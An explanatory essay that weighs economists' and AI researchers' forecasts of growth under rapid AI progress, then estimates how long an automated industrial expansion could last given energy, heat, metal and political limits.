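Karger and colleagues asked economists what would happen if AI became much better. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours on average to complete. The final sample had 69 economists, most of whom study AI or economic growth, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes ("AI experts" in the table), 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, so the answers may not represent the profession. However, weighting the economists' answers to match the group invited made little difference.

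Respondents forecast US growth twice, first given everything they believed and then assuming "rapid" AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. It can replace every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerk, and shorten years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

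| Group | Expected growth, 2025–29 | Expected growth, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Forecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

If economists doubted only the technology, their forecasts of annual GDP growth should have jumped once they assumed it. Their median forecast rose by only one percentage point, to 3.5%, even for the late 2040s, when such AI would have existed for more than fifteen years. That rate would match the good years after the Second World War. No group's median was close to 30%, and the median economist saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s.

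The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about how AI will progress, not about its economic effects. To test this, Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for 0.3% of the variation, while disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Respondents in a related panel in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress was more likely, but their growth forecasts were about the same.

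Two features of the survey probably pushed these forecasts down. The screen showed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents kept their forecasts too close to them. Respondents could also interpret "rapid" differently. Those who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

In the rapid scenario, the economists in effect expect people to go on doing much cognitive work after AI becomes able to do most of it. By 2050 they expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, compared with 62% now. Business and analytical jobs would make up about 20% of the labour force, roughly the same as today, although AI would by then have been better than people at most such work for two decades.

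In their written answers, respondents most often attributed this to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. Respondents also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, political unrest, and shortages of chips and energy.

### Whether a forecast of slow growth is a forecast of incomplete automation

In his summary for general readers, Binder accuses most economists of avoiding the question of what happens if AI can do human cognitive work. He writes that they usually "deny the premise". If, as he calculates, full automation would let physical output double about every year, then anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, or that people will not use it to expand production.

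This is true of Acemoglu, but it isn't much of a criticism of him. He set out to estimate the effect of foreseeable AI over ten years, and he could accept Binder's result for later, more capable technology without contradicting his estimate.

The surveyed economists are a better test because they accepted a premise close to Binder's. They forecast GDP, while Binder counts physical output and does not convert it to GDP. Their forecasts could be compatible with his if machines earn a small share of income, because machines could then multiply quickly without raising GDP much. But the economists also expect workers to receive 45% of income in 2050 if progress is rapid, down from about 55% now, which leaves 55% for the owners of capital and other assets. If all of that went to machines that doubled every year, the machines would at first add 0.55 × 0.69 = 0.38, or 38 percentage points, to the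 yearly growth rate. Even if nothing else contributed, GDP growth of 3.5% would leave room for machines to grow by only about 6% a year.

This comparison is rough, since it combines medians from separate questions and some of that 55% is rent on land or monopoly profit, but these details are too small to explain the gap between 6% and a yearly doubling. So Binder's inference holds for these economists: they are implicitly forecasting that machines will not take over production and multiply. However, they doubt that firms would use the technology and do not deny that it could exist, so "deny the premise" misdescribes them.

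Binder argues that slow adoption can delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether AI that can do most cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects adoption to be quick, because a capable AI is more like a newly arrived skilled worker than like the car or the railway. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an AI that can do a whole job can in principle use the same software and talk to the same colleagues as the person it replaces.

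The replies are more convincing for 2050 than for 2030. When such AI arrives, the factories and machines needed to automate production will not yet exist, and even Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double from that point. Modest growth before 2030 would therefore not be surprising. Growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s would be harder to explain if AI and robots had long been as cheap and reliable as people at most tasks, because firms would have had to pass up enormous profits for more than fifteen years.

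The economists could still be partly right if AI does most cognitive work but not all of it, because the tasks that machines can't do may limit everything else. Binder answers that displaced workers could move to those tasks. If people had to keep doing one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and he expects AI developers to have automated the last tasks by then. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes 4.3 years, which is not long to automate the hardest tasks, or to retrain millions of people if the remaining tasks include surgery. Those tasks would still limit growth, but probably only after an expansion far larger than any the economists forecast.

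### Economists who leave out robots

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman also says that some economists grant that AI will do all mental work but assume that it will never have a body. On that assumption, physical work limits growth, because plumbers and carpenters use their hands, and even truck drivers load and unload. When he presses economists to suppose that AI could do every job, he says, they often reply that this is too different from current technology to be interesting. He thinks economists have no special authority to rule out a technology on the grounds that its economic effects would be very large.

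Without robots, Shulman still expects a large expansion, with people acting as hands for AI systems, much as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. Output would be limited by the number of human hands once every worker was doing this. But he regards the assumption that AI would do cognitive work without robots as close to a contradiction, because controlling a robot and designing a better one are both cognitive work. He suggests that a better argument for slow growth would be that robots and solar panels are already near the limits of how quickly they can pay back their cost. Even then, the doubling time would be one to four years, far below the 20 years implied by annual growth of 3.5%.

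Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job would have much of what it needs to control a machine, because some of those jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move. He also doesn't think the machines need dexterous hands. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch.

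These examples show that crude hardware can do skilled work under good control, but not that it can do the work quickly. Remote operators usually take much longer over a task than they would with their own hands. This matters because growth depends on how much a robot produces in a year. An engineer may also understand perfectly how a pipe fits together and still lack a plumber's manual skill. Leaving robots out altogether is hard to justify, but it is reasonable to expect them later than office automation, as Davidson and Hadshar do.

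### What electricity, computers and older history show

In *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether history supports a forecast of explosive growth, which they defined as growth at least ten times as fast as the past century's average, lasting at least a decade. They supposed that AI could do most or all of what people do. Clancy, an economist, put the chance of such growth at 10 to 20%, and Besiroglu, who also co-wrote the review of objections to explosive growth, put it at 65%.

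Clancy's main evidence is that electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed daily life without changing the growth rate. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, and these inventions don't stand out on a chart of it. Machines have taken over work from dockers, assembly workers and human calculators, and the people they replaced moved to other jobs. Firms have always had good reason to automate whatever work was most expensive. Clancy asks why automating cognitive work should be different.

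Besiroglu points to a longer record, in which growth sped up with farming and again with industry, so accelerations of the size he expects have happened before. He explains them by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. Electricity and computers didn't restart the loop because they couldn't replace people in general. AI that can replace people would restart it, because investment could then increase the number of minds.

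The loop in which extra output produced extra inventors must have broken at some point, or growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century. Besiroglu attributes this to the biological limit on how fast people can reproduce, but world population grows by about 1% a year, well below the roughly 4% that biology allows. Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which did much to establish 30% a year as the usual threshold for explosive growth, argues more plausibly that the loop broke because people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer.

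Clancy replied that the computing power used to train AI had increased 100-million-fold in a decade without changing the rate of economic growth. (Besiroglu gave that figure, but he also said that this computing power doubled every six months, which would be only about a one-million-fold increase in a decade.) Shulman's explanation is that until recently computers have added very little to the world's total thinking capacity. If a leading AI chip does about as much computing as a human brain, ten million new chips raise the total from 8 billion brains' worth to 8.01 billion.

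The same comparison suggests that a change might not be visible until late. If there were ten million chips at first and their number doubled every ten months, artificial capacity would match that of all human brains after eight years. After four years, it would be only about 3% of the human total. This assumes software as efficient as the brain, and less efficient software would delay the effect further.

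The steady growth of the past century is good evidence that partial automation leaves the growth rate roughly unchanged. It is much weaker evidence about full automation, because no earlier machine could do the work of people in general. The older accelerations are weaker evidence than Besiroglu suggests, because the data are so uncertain, and they support his case only if AI replaces people widely enough to restart the feedback loop. Both historical arguments therefore depend on how complete automation will be, which we can't determine from history.

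### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth had already begun to accelerate. He defines a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth rise rapidly. His model produces one if information technology can easily replace other inputs, because spending then shifts towards the input that improves fastest, and the whole economy increasingly grows at that input's pace.

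If the model is right, several changes should appear in economic statistics before a singularity. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post, summarises Nordhaus's six tests for them. One is whether productivity growth is speeding up, and it was slowing. Another is whether capital's share of income is rising towards 100%. It had risen, but if its trend continued, a singularity would still be a century or more away. The trend in information technology's share of capital gives a similar result. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

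Later figures from Karger and colleagues would not change that conclusion. US total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year in the five years to 2025. Capital and other assets received about 45% of income, and the economists forecast that this share would rise to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At that pace, it would take more than a hundred years after 2050 to reach 100%.

The tests would work well only if the approach were gradual. If AI capacity can go from 3% of the human total to parity in four years, national accounts would give little warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* revives Nordhaus's question with a set of regularly updated indicators, on the grounds that AI has advanced faster than almost anyone anticipated. It measures direct economic effects rather than more speculative leading signs, which makes its readings more reliable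 but means they will tend to confirm a change after it has started.

### AI and robots in 2026

AI is now far more capable than the systems from which Acemoglu drew his inputs. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI had begun to produce original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Such work used to take skilled people days or longer. But a computer can often check the results, so these advances don't refute Acemoglu's point about tasks with no clear measure of success. Binder also considers current systems far from able to do everything a skilled employee can. He compares an AI agent running a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand, and he has tried and failed to automate his own job.

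The economic data show much less change. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted about 3% of US working hours in 2024. If it saved 27% of the labour in those hours, as in Acemoglu's inputs, output per hour would have risen by about 0.9% in total, which is easy to miss among several years of ordinary fluctuations. Weak productivity statistics therefore strongly suggest that firms had not yet reorganised around AI, but they are poor evidence about what it can do.

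Studies of AI's effect on jobs have had mixed results. One found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Economists in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers, but it had little to do with whether their employers used AI. Another study found that wages in highly exposed American sectors had not fallen. Binder observes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. This weakens the argument from slow adoption, but using AI as a tool is a much smaller step than handing a whole job over to it.

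Robots have further to go than AI that does cognitive work. By Binder's account, they can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, so price is no longer the main obstacle. Robots still struggle to do varied work quickly and reliably in unfamiliar places. An industrial explosion depends on mining, construction and repair, which are much harder than folding laundry. The evidence from 2026 makes the claim that AI will do most cognitive work considerably more believable than it was when Acemoglu made his estimate, but it only weakly supports the same claim about physical work.

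## How long fast growth could last and where it would stop

A fruit fly population that doubles every two and a half days soon runs out of food or space, and machines that multiplied as fast would soon run out of resources on Earth. The machines' growth rate determines how soon they reach that limit, while their total growth depends on how far today's economy is from it.

People use about 18 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of power on average. If the thin one-year solar panels that Binder designed covered all the Earth's land, they would deliver about 6,000 TW, or 333 times as much. Energy use could therefore double only about 8.4 times before the land ran out.

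The 6,000 TW figure is optimistic because it assumes that Antarctica gets as much sun as a good desert site and that nobody keeps any land for farms, forests or cities. But if the limit is off by a factor of two, the number of doublings changes by only one. Output could also keep growing after energy use levels off, if machines use energy more efficiently.

### Eight doublings at different speeds

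The table shows how long 8.4 doublings would take. In the last four rows, the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every b doublings of the economy, because technology improves with experience.

| How fast the economy doubles | Time to reach 6,000 TW | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8.4 years | 1 year |
| Every two weeks | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| Faster with experience, b = 5 | 6.7 years | 6 months |
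| Faster with experience, b = 3 | 5.1 years | 3 months |
| Faster with experience, b = 2 | 3.8 years | 3 weeks |
| Faster with experience, b = 1 | 2.0 years | 1.4 days |

With b at 3, for example, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the remaining 2.4 take three months each, for a total of about 5.1 years. If technology improved continuously instead of in steps, the same growth would take 3.7 years and end with a doubling time of 53 days.

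The doubling time can halve about 8.4/b times before the economy fills the Earth. Shortening it from a year to the Norway rat's 46 days takes three halvings, and reaching the fruit fly's 2.5 days takes about seven. The economy could therefore grow as fast as rats only if b is below 2.8, and as fast as flies only if b is below 1.2. Davidson and Hadshar's range for b is 1 to 5, and their figure for the whole economy is 3. If b is 3, the economy would run out of land shortly before it grew as fast as rats. Matching flies would require a value near 1, the most favourable end of the range.

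A higher initial growth rate would help less than faster learning. If older production methods let the economy double every six months from the beginning, it could grow as fast as rats with b as high as 4.2, but to grow as fast as flies it would still need b below about 1.4.

Growth is more likely to start slowly. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation and two more years to double again, because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries. If each later doubling took a year, reaching 6,000 TW would take about 12 years, compared with 8.4 years if every doubling took a year.

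Research could also produce better designs before production had grown much. The economy could double every two weeks from the start only if engineers had something like Binder's solar power system ready on the first day and every other industry grew as fast.

### Why Davidson and Hadshar expect faster doublings

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the number of robots could be doubling in less than a day before it reaches the Earth's limit. An appendix to *The Industrial Explosion* starts from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots that companies had built by 2025. It ends with 100 trillion, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power if each robot used 100 watts, like a human body. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. With b at 3, the doubling time would halve ten times, from a year to about nine hours.

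Their limit of 5% of sunlight, about 10,000 TW, is only 0.7 doublings above Binder's 6,000 TW. Almost all the difference in the number of doublings comes from the starting point. A hundred thousand robots at 100 watts each use 10 megawatts, about as much as a small town. It takes 21 doublings to get from there to the 18 TW that the world economy already uses, and nine more to reach the limit.

Counting doublings from a tiny stock is right for robots and other new products, such as the one-year solar panels. But industries like steel and cement are already large and have far fewer doublings left, so 8.4 doublings is the better guide for the economy as a whole unless new products replace the old ones.

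Davidson and Hadshar come close to this point in a footnote, where they write that if the world starts close to its carrying capacity, growth will have less time to speed up and will peak at a lower rate. Measured by energy, the world is far nearer to that capacity than it would seem from a count of 100,000 robots.

### Heat, land and metals

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman points out that with enough nuclear power stations the oceans would eventually boil. Davidson and Hadshar write that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun.

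Serious trouble would begin much earlier. Spread over the Earth's surface, 6,000 TW is about 12 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, so 6,000 TW from nuclear reactors would warm it by roughly 9°C. Keeping the extra heat to 1 watt per square metre, which would warm the planet by a little under 1°C, would limit nuclear power to about 510 TW. Energy use could then double fewer than five times.

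Solar panels add less heat because the sunlight would have reached the Earth anyway. They add heat only if they are darker than the surface they cover, and over forest or open sea the difference is small. Deserts get the most sun, but their pale sand reflects perhaps a third of it. Panels there that reflected only a tenth would add slightly more heat than they delivered in electricity.

People would also want to keep most land for other uses. If they allowed panels on a tenth of the land, energy use would stop growing at 600 TW, after five doublings. Growth would also peak at a slower rate under a lower limit, because industry would gain less experience before reaching it. With b at 3, the economy would reach 600 TW after four years, when its doubling time was still six months.

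Most sunlight falls on the oceans, and Shulman suggests collecting it with floating solar platforms. He observes that living things use very little of this light. All the world's plants and algae together store energy at a rate of only roughly 100 TW, partly because nutrients sink out of the sunlit water and plants, unlike machines, cannot pump them back up. But he adds that a rich society might prefer to leave the oceans alone and move its most energy-intensive computing into space.

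Metals would become a problem sooner than land. The next table compares the metals Binder's solar power system would need with known reserves, meaning deposits that miners could profitably extract today.

| Material | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 6,000 TW | Reserves | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 million tonnes | 18 million | At most 0.19 million | About 60 TW |
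| Iodine | 9.1 million tonnes | 541 million | 6.3 million | About 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 million tonnes | 74 million | 6 million | About 500 TW |
| Copper | 88 million tonnes | 5,269 million | 980 million | About 1,100 TW |

Caesium and iodine would run short after only two doublings. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. The panels need caesium only in their light-absorbing layers, and Binder thinks designs without it should be possible. These shortages would therefore probably force manufacturers to change the design rather than stop growth.

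Copper is a more serious constraint. Binder expects it to limit the system only after panels cover most of the land, which fits estimates of 5 to 6 billion tonnes that include undiscovered deposits. But the copper resources he lists for comparison, 1.5 billion tonnes, would run out when panels covered little more than a quarter of the land, and the rest of the economy would need copper too. Aluminium could replace much of the copper.

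Panels and cables that last one year would also have to be replaced every year after growth stopped. At 1,000 TW the system would contain nearly 900 million tonnes of copper. If recyclers lost 5% of that copper each year, mines would have to supply 44 million tonnes a year, about twice what they produce now. By then owners would no longer gain much from building quickly, so they would have good reason to return to equipment that lasts for decades.

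### Beyond Earth

Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat. Going from 6,000 TW to the Sun's whole output would take about 36 more doublings. That would take 36 years if the economy doubled every year, or 17 months if it doubled every two weeks.

That many doublings would allow far more learning than is possible on Earth. With b at 3, the doubling time could halve another 12 times, which would take it well below the fly's. But distance would be a difficulty, because cargo sent with today's rockets takes about seven months to reach Mars, and an economy that doubled every two weeks would grow more than 30,000-fold in that time. Shipments from Earth would soon be negligible for such an economy, so each settlement would have to copy all its own equipment using local rock and sunlight.

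Growth can't stay exponential beyond the solar system, because nothing travels faster than light. After t years of expansion, an economy can at most have reached everything within t light years. If stars are spread evenly, the resources in that sphere grow with the cube of t, and

growth rate = 3/t

The highest possible growth rate is then 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. The nearest stars like the Sun are more than four light years away, so an economy that had filled the solar system by doubling every year would have to wait at least four years for any energy from them.

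### How much people would save

Owners who consume part of their output slow growth down long before any physical limit does. Economists often describe the choice with a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − ρ) / η

The maximum growth rate here is how fast the economy would grow if its owners reinvested everything. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value the future than the present, partly because a disaster might prevent them from enjoying it. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

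Binder cites estimates of η between 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. After allowing for poorer ores, new energy sources and construction delays, his maximum growth rate is 0.59 a year. If η is 1.5 and ρ is 0.1, the economy grows at 0.33 a year and doubles about every two years. Binder's own illustration gives almost the same doubling time, 2.2 years, or 1.2 years if equipment runs continuously.

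A discount rate of 0.1 is very high and makes sense only if people think disaster is quite likely. At a more usual rate of 0.02, the doubling time would be 1.8 years, and the economy would reinvest almost two-thirds of what it could. That share is high, but China has invested more than 40% of its output for about two decades despite much lower returns. With a doubling time of 2.2 years, energy use would take 18 years to reach 6,000 TW.

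### Who would want so much output

A reader of Binder's series asked why consumer demand doesn't limit growth, since nobody wants to buy a car every other day. Another reader replied that automated factories can sell to one another, and that their owners might want unlimited weapons or monuments. The first reader thought these were special cases and not what people usually mean by economic growth.

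Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so ordinary wants are enough to explain the early part of the expansion, but they explain the other five doublings much less well. Shulman expects richer people to spend more on housing and medicine, and governments to spend more on defence, but he also expects AI and robots to provide services very cheaply.

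After the first tenfold increase, growth would depend increasingly on investors who want to own more machines, demand for computing, and governments that fear their rivals. If none of these were strong, growth would stop well before the land ran out, because factories can keep selling to each other only while their owners have a reason to want more factories.

### Regulation and rivalry between states

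Governments could also decide to slow or stop the expansion. Binder accepts that regulation would slow it but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to give them up, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the machines.

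Shulman makes a similar argument about small countries. A government like that of the United Arab Emirates might multiply its people's incomes a hundredfold by allowing what larger countries forbid, and other governments would see the results. He contrasts this with civilian nuclear power, which many countries restricted. Those restrictions led only to slightly more expensive electricity and more air pollution, and France could not use its reactors to supply the whole world. No country lost the Cold War because it lacked nuclear power stations. Nuclear weapons did matter in the rivalry between the great powers, which all built them.

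The summary of Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder likewise describes restraint as unstable under competition, and mentions annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Binder's growth rates only partly support the claim about regulation. They are based on the methods of American companies that already followed American rules, but they leave out time spent waiting for permission to build. A government that approved new power stations at today's pace could hold growth far below these rates.

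One weakness in the argument that some country will always allow fast growth is that a small country has little land. Covering the whole United Arab Emirates with Binder's solar panels would deliver about 3 TW, roughly 20 times the country's current energy use. To grow a hundredfold, it would need nuclear power, or access to the sea or to other countries' land.

A small country would also have to import its first robots and chips. Wiblin says in the interview that one Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Shulman says that Dutch participation is very important to American export controls. A few governments could therefore restrict the rest, but only if they agreed to, and only for some years, until other countries could make such equipment themselves.

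Nuclear weapons are also an ambiguous precedent. Nine countries have them, but many others that could have built them have not, partly because allies protect them. This suggests that most countries might accept limits on automated industry if the strongest powers did the same and offered protection. Rivalry could also lead to sabotage or war before any country grew very large, since a country that expected rivals to outgrow it would have a motive to act early.

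Wiblin also objected that after a few doublings people would be rich, have much more to lose, and perhaps have better ways to check whether other countries were keeping an agreement, so they might choose to slow down. Shulman replied that fear for one's safety can also be a reason to race, because the prospect of another country growing at full speed is frightening. But he conceded that growth could slow significantly if the great powers could agree to limit the military danger. He said even someone strongly in favour of growth might be content with an economy that doubled every year instead of every month.

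The argument from rivalry gives good reason to doubt that the world would permanently ban automated industry, but it is a much weaker reason to expect growth near the maximum rate. A ban fails if one country holds out, whereas rivals who each doubled their economies every two years could keep the balance between them, as long as they could verify what the others were doing.

### Military power

A country that reinvests more than its rival quickly outgrows it. Suppose two economies start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces more than twice as much as the second. Binder adds that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and that an automated arsenal would need few soldiers or defence workers. Countries with small populations could then be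 major military powers.

A head start at the beginning would be worth less than this, because the first doubling takes longer. A fourfold advantage in industry would not by itself protect a country from its rival's nuclear missiles. Shulman's argument that deterrence could break down depends on much larger differences. He imagines thousands of interceptors for each missile, and swarms of tiny drones that find and sabotage the weapons before launch. Such defenses might be possible if economies doubled every month, because a one-year lead would then make one country's economy 4,096 times as large as its rival's, but with yearly doubling the same lead would make it only twice as large.

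The leading country would stop growing once its land was full, so a rival with as much land would reach the same size a little later. Shulman therefore worries most about resources that nobody owns yet. The leader could put machines on the open ocean, the Moon and the asteroids while its rivals were still growing at home, and could keep that advantage permanently. The Outer Space Treaty bans national claims to territory in space, but Shulman thinks it might not prevent industrial expansion there. He argues that countries should negotiate guarantees before anyone has such a lead.

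### Time for a political response

Shulman compares keeping fixed election dates during such growth to having a British prime minister who won office in 1800 still governing today. An economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold in a four-year term. If it doubled every two weeks, it could grow from today's size to the limit between two sessions of a parliament.

Warning signs would also come late. At any growth rate, half of the final total is built during the last doubling. Once solar panels covered half the available land, the government would have a year to decide about the other half if the economy doubled every year, but only two weeks if it doubled every two weeks. AI could draft laws and analyse their effects quickly, but voters and negotiators would still need time to understand what they were agreeing to.

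The first doubling of energy production is therefore an especially valuable time for governments to act. If it takes about four years, as Binder estimates, they would have roughly one electoral term in which the change was visible but not yet overwhelming. Shulman thinks some measures must begin even earlier, such as a system for tracking where AI chips are, which would need years of negotiation and testing before governments could rely on it.

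### Incomes

People might not feel much richer at first. Binder expects investors to bid against consumers for machinery, materials and builders, so the prices of physical goods would rise in the early years. He thinks more people might work in factories during this boom, even as AI replaced office workers. He estimates that within about a decade of full automation, the economy could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American.

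Shulman is not worried that people who lose their jobs will be poor. Governments in some countries already spend half of national income. If output rose a hundredfold and they kept redistributing the same share, people would on average be far richer than today, even without wages. The gain would be smaller if scarce human services limited total output, but it could still be large.

Shulman also thinks redistribution would do less economic harm once growth reached its limits. High taxes on wages and investment now discourage work and saving, but when land and the right to release heat are the scarce inputs, governments could auction them at the market price without reducing the supply. To show how large this income might be, he imagines someone who could earn $500,000 a year in wages but would receive $100 million from a share in natural resources.

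How countries divided these resources would matter a great deal. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have about three each. If each country kept the income from its own land, Canadians would draw income from more than a thousand times as much land per person as Singaporeans. Allocating heat-release permits by population would be much more equal.

Whether citizens received any of this would depend on politics. Binder points out that governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given people some power over them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their citizens, and full automation could put every government in that position. Shulman thinks democracies would redistribute generously, but he shares the concern about dictatorships, where automated police could remove one of the last practical checks on a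 ruler. He hopes that people could at least emigrate, since such a government would lose little by letting them go, but that would help only if richer countries let them in.
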